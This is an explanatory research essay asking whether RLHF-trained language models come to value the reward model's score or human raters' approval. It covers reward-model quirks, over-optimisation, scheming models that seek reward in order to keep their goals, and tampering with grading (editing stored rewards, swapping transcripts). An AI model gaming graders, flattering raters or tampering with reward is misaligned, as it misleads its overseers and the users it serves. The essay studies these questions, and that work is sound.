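# Do language models come to value the reward model's judgment rather than human approval?

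## How does a reward model stand in for human raters, and where does it depart from them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns to predict text, which is a different task from answering a question well. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can say which of two answers is better, and RLHF uses those choices as a training signal. Training needs a score for every new answer the model writes, and people cannot read that many. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose, and use it to score the answers.

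The raters are the people who compare answers, and the policy is the language model being trained. A policy that learned to seek approval might be seeking the reward model's score or the raters' good opinion. The same answers usually earn both, so which one the policy seeks matters only when the score and the raters disagree.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic form of the method, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as raters. They first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the policy answered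 another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. These last prompts had no human labels, so any influence the raters had on this stage came through the reward model.

The reward model worked as a stand-in for human raters. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Contractors who hadn't supplied any of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as contractors who had.

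Developers usually build the reward model out of a language model, adding an output layer that returns a single number. To get from choices to numbers they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

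Fitting adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second. If 73 raters in 100 pick the first answer, the total penalty is lowest when the gap is very close to 1. So a score gap measures how reliably raters choose one answer over another, which differs a little from how much better they think it is. A trivial improvement that every rater notices can produce a larger gap than an important one that raters disagree about.

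A reward model also combines many influences into a single score. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among them, along with the rater's culture and the interface in which the rater made the choice.

### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model exists, the policy's training has a precise objective. In the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), slightly tidied, it is

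$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the prompts come from a pool $\rho$. The reward model, with fitted parameters $\phi$, gives each answer a score $r_\phi$. Since $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, the first term is the average score of the policy's answers.

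The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy shifts towards answers that the frozen copy would rarely have written. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

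The objective has an exact solution, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses in a rearranged form: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows the effect of $\beta$. If the frozen copy was equally likely to write the two answers with scores of 2.0 and 1.0, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy favours the first by 73 to 27, the same split as the raters'. With $\beta = 0.1$ it favours the first by about 22,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore turns a mild preference into a near-certainty, and it also amplifies the reward model's errors. If the two answers were equally good and the reward model scored one of them 0.2 too high, the policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would be about seven times as likely to write that one as the other.

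The textbook derives direct preference optimisation from the same solution. This method trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so a policy trained only this way has never been trained to maximise a reward model's score.

### Networks for the same job, different scores

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe a weakness in this design that they call "objective mismatch". Developers fit the reward model to agree with raters' choices, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and judge the finished model by benchmarks and further human preferences. Success at one of these is not mathematically guaranteed to carry over to the next. Lambert and Calandra add that reward models often reach no more than 60 to 75% agreement with comparisons held back from training. If raters themselves split 73 to 27 over a pair of answers,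 no reward model can predict more than 73% of their choices on it. Some of the shortfall is therefore disagreement among people, but we can't tell how much from the accuracy figure alone.

A more direct approach is to look at which answers reward models score highly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark, with a single prompt, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, a word fragment or a symbol) as a possible answer. There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

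The rankings differed a good deal, even between two reward models from one developer. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and had mostly scraps of computer code at the bottom.

Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with people's, using a website where some 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. This means that a model and the visitors put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order, and two models roughly 78%.

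The lower figure warrants some caution. The visitors were not the raters whose choices had trained these models, and they saw pictures. The models' prompt for this test allowed answers of several words, but they averaged only about two, which is unusual input for a network built to score paragraphs. These problems are less able to explain the differences between models, since all ten were given the same prompt.

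### Why the score and the raters part ways

One cause is a shortage of comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up the "love" and "freedom" result by training reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The Llama-based models scored words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma-based ones scored words about relationships higher. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped changing. With more data it shrank further, and the two families came close together at roughly 100,000 comparisons. With a third family, Qwen, the gap had not closed even then. The raters cannot be the source of this difference, because both networks learned from the same raters' choices. Where the comparisons do not settle a score, it seems to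 depend on leanings the network already had from its original training on text.

Reward models also depart from human raters by learning shortcuts. A comparison records which answer the rater chose but not why, so the model can learn to rely on any feature that tends to accompany chosen answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which is close to chance.

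Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how these cues affect reward models' scores. They had a language model rewrite answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people chose between the answers in each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with the people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models', so people slightly disfavored the features that the reward models favored.

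They then retrained the reward models with extra comparisons in which the answer with the feature was the rejected one. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, which is decent evidence that the mix of training examples caused the problem. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a developer who watched only that benchmark would have missed both the problem and the fix.

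The same mechanism may explain why names of minority groups scored very low as answers to a positive question in the single-token study. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that raters rejected.

The remaining cause is that the reward model has to score kinds of answers that no rater compared. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from policies that had only been through the imitation stage, and reinforcement learning then changes how the policy writes. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new comparisons on the current policy and repeat the cycle. This helps, but the data always lags behind the policy.

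A reward model can give strange scores to text far from its training data. Christian and colleagues ran a search program that swapped tokens to raise one reward model's score. As an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, the word "LOVE" scored about 4.6, but it scored 9.0 with asterisks around it, the marks for bold type. For a longer answer about the best thing ever, the search found a string that scored 9.7 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A policy in ordinary training is unlikely to produce that string, because the frozen copy would almost never produce it and the KL penalty would sharply reduce the reward for it. Much of the penalty's purpose is to keep the policy near the kind of answer for which the scores have some support. When the penalty is too weak, the result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

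### Biases that raters share and biases that they do not

Some of these departures are more useful than others for working out what a policy seeks. Suppose a policy learns to favour bulleted lists during training. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models and people disagreed about list structure in only about 15% of cases, because people liked the lists too. A policy would therefore write lists whether it sought the reward model's score or the raters' good opinion, so this behaviour doesn't identify the referent, meaning the thing in the world that the approval-seeking is about. The same is true of long answers wherever raters also favour length.

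Jargon and vagueness are more informative because the reward models disagreed with the human majority on them more than half the time. A feature like this, which the reward model scores higher than its raters would on reflection, is a quirk. Seeking the reward model's approval and seeking human approval lead to different behavior only where there is a quirk. A policy that kept writing vaguely after learning that readers dislike vagueness and the reward model favors it might be seeking the score. It might also be writing vaguely out of habit, so a test needs a quirk, but a quirk alone doesn't settle which explanation is right.

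Quirks are harder to identify than this suggests. The raters who produced the training data leaned slightly towards jargon, while the people who later judged the rewritten pairs leaned away from it. The two groups saw different material, and the jargon stood out more in the rewritten pairs. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from OpenAI. It examines two reward models, one fitted to the choices of people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other to those of experts on the company's policies. The first gave higher scores to confident answers that accepted the user's premise, and to answers that delivered a concrete product, even with minor inaccuracies. The second favoured accuracy and brevity. Some of the contrast arose because the two groups had seen different prompts and answers. Still, a feature that looks like a quirk when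 compared with the experts' judgments may accurately reflect those of ordinary users.

Raters and developers can also want different things. Sodhi and colleagues examined another reward model, trained on people's comparisons of how web pages looked, that scored a handsome page with broken buttons above a plainer one. This is a failure from the developer's point of view, but it doesn't depart from the raters' judgments, which were about looks.

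### Other graders in current training

Reward models fitted to human choices are now used alongside other graders. A grader is anything that scores the policy's output. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three kinds of reward in use: human feedback, automatic checks for mathematics and code, and rubrics. Checks for code are often unit tests, small programs that run the policy's code and check whether it behaves correctly. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and another language model acts as a judge, scoring how well an answer meets each one.

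Developers combine automatic checks with rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a case in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than either alone. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, a judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, the program takes a weighted average, and rewards for format, citations and use of search are added to it.

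How a score departs from its intended aim depends on the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may not achieve the aim that the rubric approximates. Judges also have their own biases. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time and reward models came close to that rate, while language-model judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. A preference for flattery may therefore be shared by raters and the reward model in one training run but specific to the grader in another.

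Some of these arrangements are also further removed from the raters' opinion. A unit test involves no rater. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its judge to reproduce the median scores of several frontier models, so no person needs to have compared the answers. For a policy trained that way, "what the raters would think" could only mean something less direct, such as the opinion of whoever wrote the rubric.

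## What would it mean for a model to value the reward model's judgment?

A policy's training score is produced in several steps, and the policy could come to care about any of them. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later, describes these steps as a single reward process. Something collects data about what the policy did, and a person or a reward model evaluates the data. A computer then stores the resulting number, and the training program uses it to update the policy's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. In ordinary chat training, the data is just the text of the answer, and the reward model evaluates it.

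Carlsmith mostly groups these links together as "reward on the episode" because they are correlated during training. An episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. If the sensors on a coffee-making robot record good coffee, the evaluation will usually be good and the stored number high. A robot that cares about the sensor readings therefore does the same things as one that cares about the number.

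He also warns that models which care about different links might generalise very differently. A model that cares about the sensor readings might interfere with the sensors, while one that cares about the stored number might edit the database. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* makes a related distinction between gaming a reward function and tampering with its inputs. A policy that writes vaguely because vague answers score well is gaming the reward model, whereas one that swaps the transcript before the reward model reads it is tampering. These differences matter more for policies that can run code on the machines that grade them, because a policy that can only write an answer has little access to anything except the evaluation.

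When a reward model does the evaluating, the raters aren't part of this chain, because their work ended with the comparisons. They never read most of what the policy writes, so a policy that wants their approval can only aim at what they would think. Carlsmith draws a distinction, which he admits is hazy, between caring about the output of a physical process and caring about something more abstract, such as the opinion of a hypothetical set of evaluators. A model that cares about a physical process has a fairly clear reason to interfere with it, but it's less obvious what a model would do if it cared about a hypothetical opinion.

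### Four policies with the same score

Knowing that a policy scores well doesn't tell us which of these things it cares about, if any. At least four hypotheses fit.

The policy may have learned habits, writing in ways that training reinforced without representing a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model can consistently earn high reward without ever reasoning about reward. The policy may instead value the reward model's score, in which case it has some idea of what the reward model is, forms beliefs about what raises the score, and writes accordingly. If it values the raters' approval, it is guided by beliefs about what those people would think. It may also value serving the user, in which case any approval it earns is a by-product of helping.

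Carlsmith compares a model that aims at the reward process to an engineer who works for good performance reviews rather than for good widgets. Suppose the company's reviews come from software fitted to the managers' past ratings. One engineer studies the software, another wants the managers to think well of her, and a third just wants the widget to work. A fourth builds widgets the way that happened to earn good reviews and never thinks about the reviews. As long as the software is accurate, all four will probably get the same rating.

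Raters' approval is distinct from the user's interests, though developers hope that raters will prefer the more helpful answer. In an exchange that Carlsmith prints, the researcher Evan Hubinger describes a model aimed at human approval as the most plausible "sycophant/reward-maximizer". Carlsmith is wary of treating approval as the goal that such training specifies. He thinks the qualities people approve of, such as helpfulness and honesty, are a more natural candidate. These goals lead to different behavior when raters make mistakes. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a policy aimed at their approval gives the wrong answer, while a policy aimed at helping gives the right one. Hubinger's term also groups human approval with reward, but these are different targets when a reward model assigns the reward.

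"Value" needs a definition too. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The agent need not represent reward explicitly. Højmark and colleagues do require an explicit representation. They define a model as seeking reward to the extent that it has some notion of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Their definition is more useful here because it ties the value to a belief, which an experimenter can change.

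Real policies may not fit any of the four descriptions cleanly. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as relative to a setting, since a model might rely on rules of thumb about satisfying users in ordinary chat but reason about graders when it writes code. Motives can also mix within one setting. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes observed misalignment as still somewhat incoherent. The question is then how much of a given policy's behaviour each hypothesis explains.

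### Valuing the score or valuing what scores well

A policy that values whatever the reward model scores highly differs from one that values particular features that happen to score highly. Philosophers call the first kind of desire *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Carlsmith illustrates something close to this with a model that receives reward for collecting gold coins and learns to want gold things in general. Coins are the only gold objects in its training environment, so the mistake doesn't lower its reward there. If someone then adds gold cupcakes that are easier to reach, the model goes for the cupcakes and its reward falls.

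Similarly, one policy might write bulleted lists because it has come to favour them for their own sake, and another because the reward model scores them well. If developers retrained the reward model to mark lists down and told both policies about the change, the policy that values the score would drop the lists, while the other would keep writing them, at least until further training penalised it for doing so.

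A policy could pick up every quirk of its reward model as a separately reinforced habit, without valuing the reward model's judgment. A quirk that the policy adopts because it has learned a fact about the reward model would be stronger evidence that it values that judgment.

### The cited year

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that cite a year, but its raters don't share this preference. Suppose also that training never reinforced the quirk in this policy, perhaps because the developers filtered out every answer that mentioned a year. The policy later learns about the quirk from documents that describe the reward model. A user then asks why their bread won't rise. The policy could mention that Louis Pasteur published work on fermentation in 1857, which is true but wouldn't help the user fix their bread.

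A policy made up of learned habits should answer as it did before, because it has no habit of citing years and no goal that would make a fact about the reward model relevant. The policy that values the raters' approval also leaves the year out, because it has no reason to think they would like the answer better with it. The policy that values serving the user leaves it out too, because the user wants to know about yeast and oven temperature. Of the four, only the policy that values the reward model's score has a reason to mention 1857.

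We can reverse the example to test for the other motives. If policies instead learned that raters like answers that cite years and the reward model is indifferent to them, only a policy that values the raters' approval should start citing years.

The prediction holds only if the policy does not infer that raters or users want years too. This is a strong assumption, because developers fit reward models to raters' choices, which makes a reward model's preference evidence of the raters' preference. Suppose a policy starts with no idea whether raters like or dislike years, and believes that reward models match their raters on such matters 80% of the time. On learning that the reward model favors years, it should become 80% confident that the raters do too. A policy that cared only about the raters would then also cite years.

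Højmark and colleagues call this problem belief transfer and ran into it in early experiments. They had trained one model to follow the preferences of OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on invented documents in which European Union law favoured a certain way of writing Python code. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Their remedy is to teach the model that the grader and another party want opposite things. In the bread example, the documents would have to state that raters mark answers down for irrelevant years.

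Belief transfer could also be a lasting feature of a policy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a model that sees itself as a helpful assistant, but training has led it to believe that users want whatever training rewards. It would behave much like a model that values the score, except that it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else. Learning this would not change the behavior of a model that values the score.

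The prediction rests on several more assumptions:

- The policy believes what it learned and brings it to mind while answering a question about bread.
- It acts as though the reward model might score this answer. If it is sure that no score is at stake, it has no reason to add the year.
- It wants the score enough to accept a slightly worse answer.
- It doesn't recognise the situation as a test. Højmark and colleagues show models that noticed a stated conflict between grader and user, treated it as a trap, and sided with the user.
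- The documents describe what the reward model favours and do not show AI systems citing years, which the policy might simply copy.

Most of these failures would hide a real motive, so a policy that leaves the year out might still value the score. Putting the year in is much better evidence that it values the score, provided the experimenter has ruled out belief transfer and copying. Experiments are needed to find out how real models respond to such changes of belief.

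### Pursuing the score for its own sake or for something else

A policy that adds the year is pursuing the score, but it may want the score for different reasons. Carlsmith calls the pursuit terminal if the model wants to do well by some part of the reward process for its own sake, and instrumental if it wants this as a means to something else. Similarly, an employee might want good reviews because he likes getting them, or because he wants a raise so he can buy a nicer house.

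Among instrumental motives for seeking reward, Carlsmith worries most about power. A model might try to earn high reward to keep its goals, because it expects training to change them if its reward is low. In an example he borrows from Hubinger and colleagues, developers train a robot to go to location A, but the robot wants to go to location B. It goes to A until training ends, then goes to B. Other instrumental motives could be harmless, as in Carlsmith's example of a model that seeks reward because it wants its designers to get raises.

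While supervision lasts, a policy that simply likes high scores and one that is protecting its goals behave the same way. Both believe that citing 1857 raises the score, so both cite it. The definition Højmark and colleagues use deliberately covers both, since under oversight each conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Telling them apart requires a case in which a high score no longer serves the second policy's further goal, which mostly means a change in supervision.

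A policy that values the raters' approval might also follow the reward model for instrumental reasons. It can't consult the raters, so it might treat the reward model's score as the best available estimate of their opinion. It would then follow the score almost everywhere, including on quirks it hadn't recognised as quirks, and depart from it only where it had learned that the raters disagreed. Routinely following the score is thus compatible with valuing human approval, and the example of the year depends on the policy knowing that the raters disagree with the score.

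### Which reward model?

Developers replace reward models, so "the reward model's score" could mean the score from one particular network or from whichever network currently scores the policy's answers. Suppose the old reward model gave answers credit for citing years and the new one doesn't. A policy that valued the old network's score would keep citing years, while a policy that valued the current network's score would stop.

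Carlsmith illustrates this distinction with dates. A model might learn to do what the 2023 reward process would reward and keep doing so in 2024, or it might learn to do what is rewarded by whatever process is in use at the time. He thinks the fixed target is less likely, because a model still following the 2023 process in 2024 would lose reward and training would correct it. This argument only works if training continues after the process changes, since otherwise training won't have favored either version.

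A policy could also value the approval of any grader, not just a reward model. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" to include a reward model in training, the scorer in an evaluation, and a monitor that watches a deployed model. Such a policy would cite years if a reward model scored them highly, and would try to pass the unit tests on a coding task. It would also seek human approval whenever a person did the scoring. Whether it followed the reward model or the raters would therefore depend on which was grading. In the example of the year, it would still follow the reward model, because the reward model is scoring the answer.

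Redwood Research adds some targets that lie very close to the score. Reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count. A model could value the return on its current action rather than the reward on the whole episode. Language models usually receive one reward at the end, so if there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the return at every step equals that reward and the two motives produce the same behaviour. A model might also want to influence how the AI behaves in deployment, and give up reward where that helped. Such a model would cite the year if high scores led developers to deploy it, but leave the year out if developers were screening for models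 that chase scores. Redwood Research sees no strong reason to expect a model that simply seeks reward over these alternatives, so a policy that cites the year may value something closely related to the score rather than the score itself.

### Does reward become a goal at all?

Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally give a policy a goal close to its reward. His essay concerns methods such as proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, in which reward makes the actions that preceded it more likely in similar situations. On his account, reward shapes how the model thinks without necessarily becoming something the model wants.

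He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash at the time, so training strengthens its tendencies to notice trash, pick it up and put it away. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Training has never strengthened any thought about pressing it, so the robot has no particular urge to do so. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would teach it to care about the button, and it would then stop putting trash away.

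Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce models that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. If he is right, we should expect a language model to learn habits and goals tied to the task. Valuing the raters' approval would need as much special explanation as valuing the reward model's score, because the language model must think about either one before training can strengthen the thought.

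Carlsmith grants that the structure of training doesn't settle whether a model seeks reward, and he calls the claim that it does "substantive". But he thinks it natural to give this claim special weight, because aiming at reward produces highly rewarded behaviour, especially in a model that understands how developers are training it. Goals that separate easily from reward are also easier to detect. If a model is driven by curiosity, developers can put it where curiosity isn't rewarded, and training will penalise it for exploring. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a similar case in the comments under Turner's essay. He expects a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world to do better by choosing actions that it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. This argument is about what training would favour, and its strength depends on how often the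 two strategies give different results.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a stronger conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from observation. When people send such an agent a large reward to signal that they are satisfied, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no later observation can refute this. The argument applies only to an agent that treats reward as evidence about its goal, and Turner denies that ordinary training produces one. Still, it shows why we can't tell from a record of high scores whether a policy values the score or what the score was meant to measure.

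The robot story fits language models imperfectly. The robot had no thoughts about the button for training to strengthen, but a language model may have read about reward models and human raters before reinforcement learning begins. Turner concedes that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways he had not analysed. He also allows that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because such thinking would help with all of them. Højmark and colleagues report that some models now reason explicitly about their graders during training, so some models do have the kind of thoughts the robot lacked. This reasoning could still be an occasional tactic in a model that mostly values something else. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to end up with some weaker values around reward, but he disputes that reward will be their main motive.

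## Would training favour the reward model over the raters as the target?

There is a simple argument that training would favour the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the raters' opinions can affect the policy only through the reward model's score. So where the score and the raters disagree, training pushes the policy towards the score.

Suppose two policies write the same answers to 96 of every 100 prompts. On the other 4, the first policy writes the answer that the reward model scores highest, while the second writes the answer that raters would prefer, which scores 2 points lower. The first policy earns an average of 4 × 2 / 100 = 0.08 points more per prompt.

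Alex Mallen gives a more general version of this argument in *Fitness-Seekers*, the Redwood Research post on motivations close to reward-seeking. Reward affects what a model learns only through the return on each action, so once we know the return, knowing the reward doesn't help us predict what training will reinforce. Mallen says the return "screens off" the reward, and the reward model's score screens off the raters' opinion in the same way.

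### Habits and mistaken beliefs earn the same points

The extra 0.08 points go to any policy that writes the high-scoring answers, whatever its reason. If the reward model overrates vagueness on those four prompts, a policy that habitually writes vaguely gets the same extra points. So does a policy that wants the raters' approval but wrongly believes that raters like vague answers. Højmark and colleagues point out that training can't penalise reward-seeking in a policy that correctly anticipates its grader, because such a policy scores as well as an aligned one. The selection argument therefore gives us reason to expect policies to pick up quirks, but we can't infer from it what they value.

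Habits may also develop first. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post with a toy model of this competition, divides a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't. Its dynamics resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k\,\Delta$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that use a strategy, $\Delta$ is the strategy's average advantage in reward, and $k$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose $k = 1$, the policy already writes vaguely on the four prompts one time in five, and it reasons about its grader one time in a hundred, always identifying the high-scoring answer when it does. $\Delta$ is then about 0.08 for both strategies, but vague writing starts out more common. It reaches half of attempts in about 17 units of training time, while reasoning about the grader would need at least 57. By then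 vague writing earns most of the extra reward, so reasoning about the grader can add little.

The result changes if the four prompts in 100 involve ten unrelated quirks. Each habit gets only a tenth of the push and needs about 170 units. Reasoning that predicts all ten quirks still benefits from all of them, and needs about 80 units even after allowing for the habits' progress. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from simulations. With more varied training environments, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out rarer, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as more specific skills do. The post warns against taking the details too seriously, and a commenter reasonably objects that if reasoning about reward only works on top of skills the model needs anyway, training may do better to improve those skills.

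### Predicting the scores of an unseen network

This example assumed that the policy could predict the reward model's quirks. That is a strong assumption, because in ordinary training the score never appears in the text that the policy reads. Each update slightly changes the policy's tendencies but leaves it no record of the score. To aim for a high score, the policy would have to rely on what it learned about reward models from its original training text and on whatever the updates have taught it.

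Rare quirks in the reward model are hard to exploit because false alarms can cancel the gains. Suppose 4 of 100 prompts have a quirk, and the policy departs from the raters' preferred answer whenever it predicts one. It gains 6 points by catching 3 of the 4. But if it also predicts a quirk on 3 of the other 96 prompts, and loses 2 points each time, it loses those 6 points. A false-alarm rate of about 3% therefore makes this strategy no better than pleasing the raters.

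*Physics of RL* explicitly assumes that the model can infer the reward function. A policy could predict some quirks of reward models, since it may have read that they tend to favour long or confident answers. But it's hard to see how it could have worked out that asterisks around the word "LOVE" would nearly double its score, as they did in the search by Christian and colleagues.

If a policy writes out a guess about its grader while reasoning, before it answers, training reinforces the guesses that lead to high scores, so the policy could develop accurate beliefs about a reward model it never sees. Each update would also reinforce the answer itself, so the policy might at the same time learn a habit of giving similar answers.

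### How much disagreement would training need?

An average gain of 0.08 points might be too small to affect what the policy learns, though random variation probably isn't the main obstacle. If episode scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 1,300 episodes with each strategy would be enough to detect a difference of 0.08 at two standard errors. By comparison, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts.

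A strong enough KL penalty can cancel most of the gain. Suppose the frozen copy would write the high-scoring answer one time in 100 and the raters' favourite the other 99 times. With a coefficient of $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the high-scoring answer about 7% of the time, despite its 2-point advantage. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes that answer almost always. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a coefficient of 0.0001, which would offer practically no protection here. The penalty depends only on the answers, so it is the same for a policy that values the score and one that writes the same answers out of habit.

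Even without a penalty, training may stop before it corrects a policy with the wrong goal. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which two goals call for different behaviour, and let $\varepsilon$ be how far below the best possible average return training might stop, with returns scaled to run from 0 to 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as successfully trained, because it loses at most 1 in each of those situations. In the example with 100 prompts, a policy that pleased the raters would lose 0.08 points. If scores span 10 points, that is 0.008 on this scale, so the policy would come within 1% of the best possible return.

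Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how rare the disagreements could be by training a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner worked nearly as well as going to the cheese. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in at least about 10% of the training mazes. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of cases was enough to teach the mouse to go to the cheese. They also cite an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a platform game in which agents can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin at the end. Moving the coin in 2% of levels prevented this.

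Here the cheese corresponds to the score, because training rewards it, and the corner corresponds to the raters' approval. A disagreement rate of 4% would have corrected the policy in some of these environments but not in others. The agents were small networks with no prior knowledge of language, so their thresholds may not carry over to language models. Still, the experiments show that training can leave a policy with a goal that is slightly wrong.

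Abdel Sadek and colleagues favour a different method, which searches for situations where the policy falls furthest short of the best return and trains on those more often. In the corner maze, it worked with disagreements as rare as 1%. They assume the reward is reliable in these rare situations. With a flawed reward model, the same method would find the prompts where pleasing raters lowers the score, and so push the policy harder towards the reward model's errors.

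### Are raters easier to aim at?

A language model learns a lot about people before reinforcement learning begins, because people wrote most of its training text and are the subject of much of it. It learns what they find helpful, rude or convincing. Reward models appear mostly in technical writing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the goal an agent learns depends mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm, and that a substitute for the rewarded goal may be easier to learn. The raters' approval could be such a substitute.

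An early lead may also reinforce itself. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. If a policy begins by considering how a person would react to its answer, that strategy works on 96 prompts in 100, so training keeps reinforcing it. In *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, Anders and Alex suggest that a model might similarly bring goals that reach beyond the episode into reinforcement learning and keep them if the selection pressure against them is weak.

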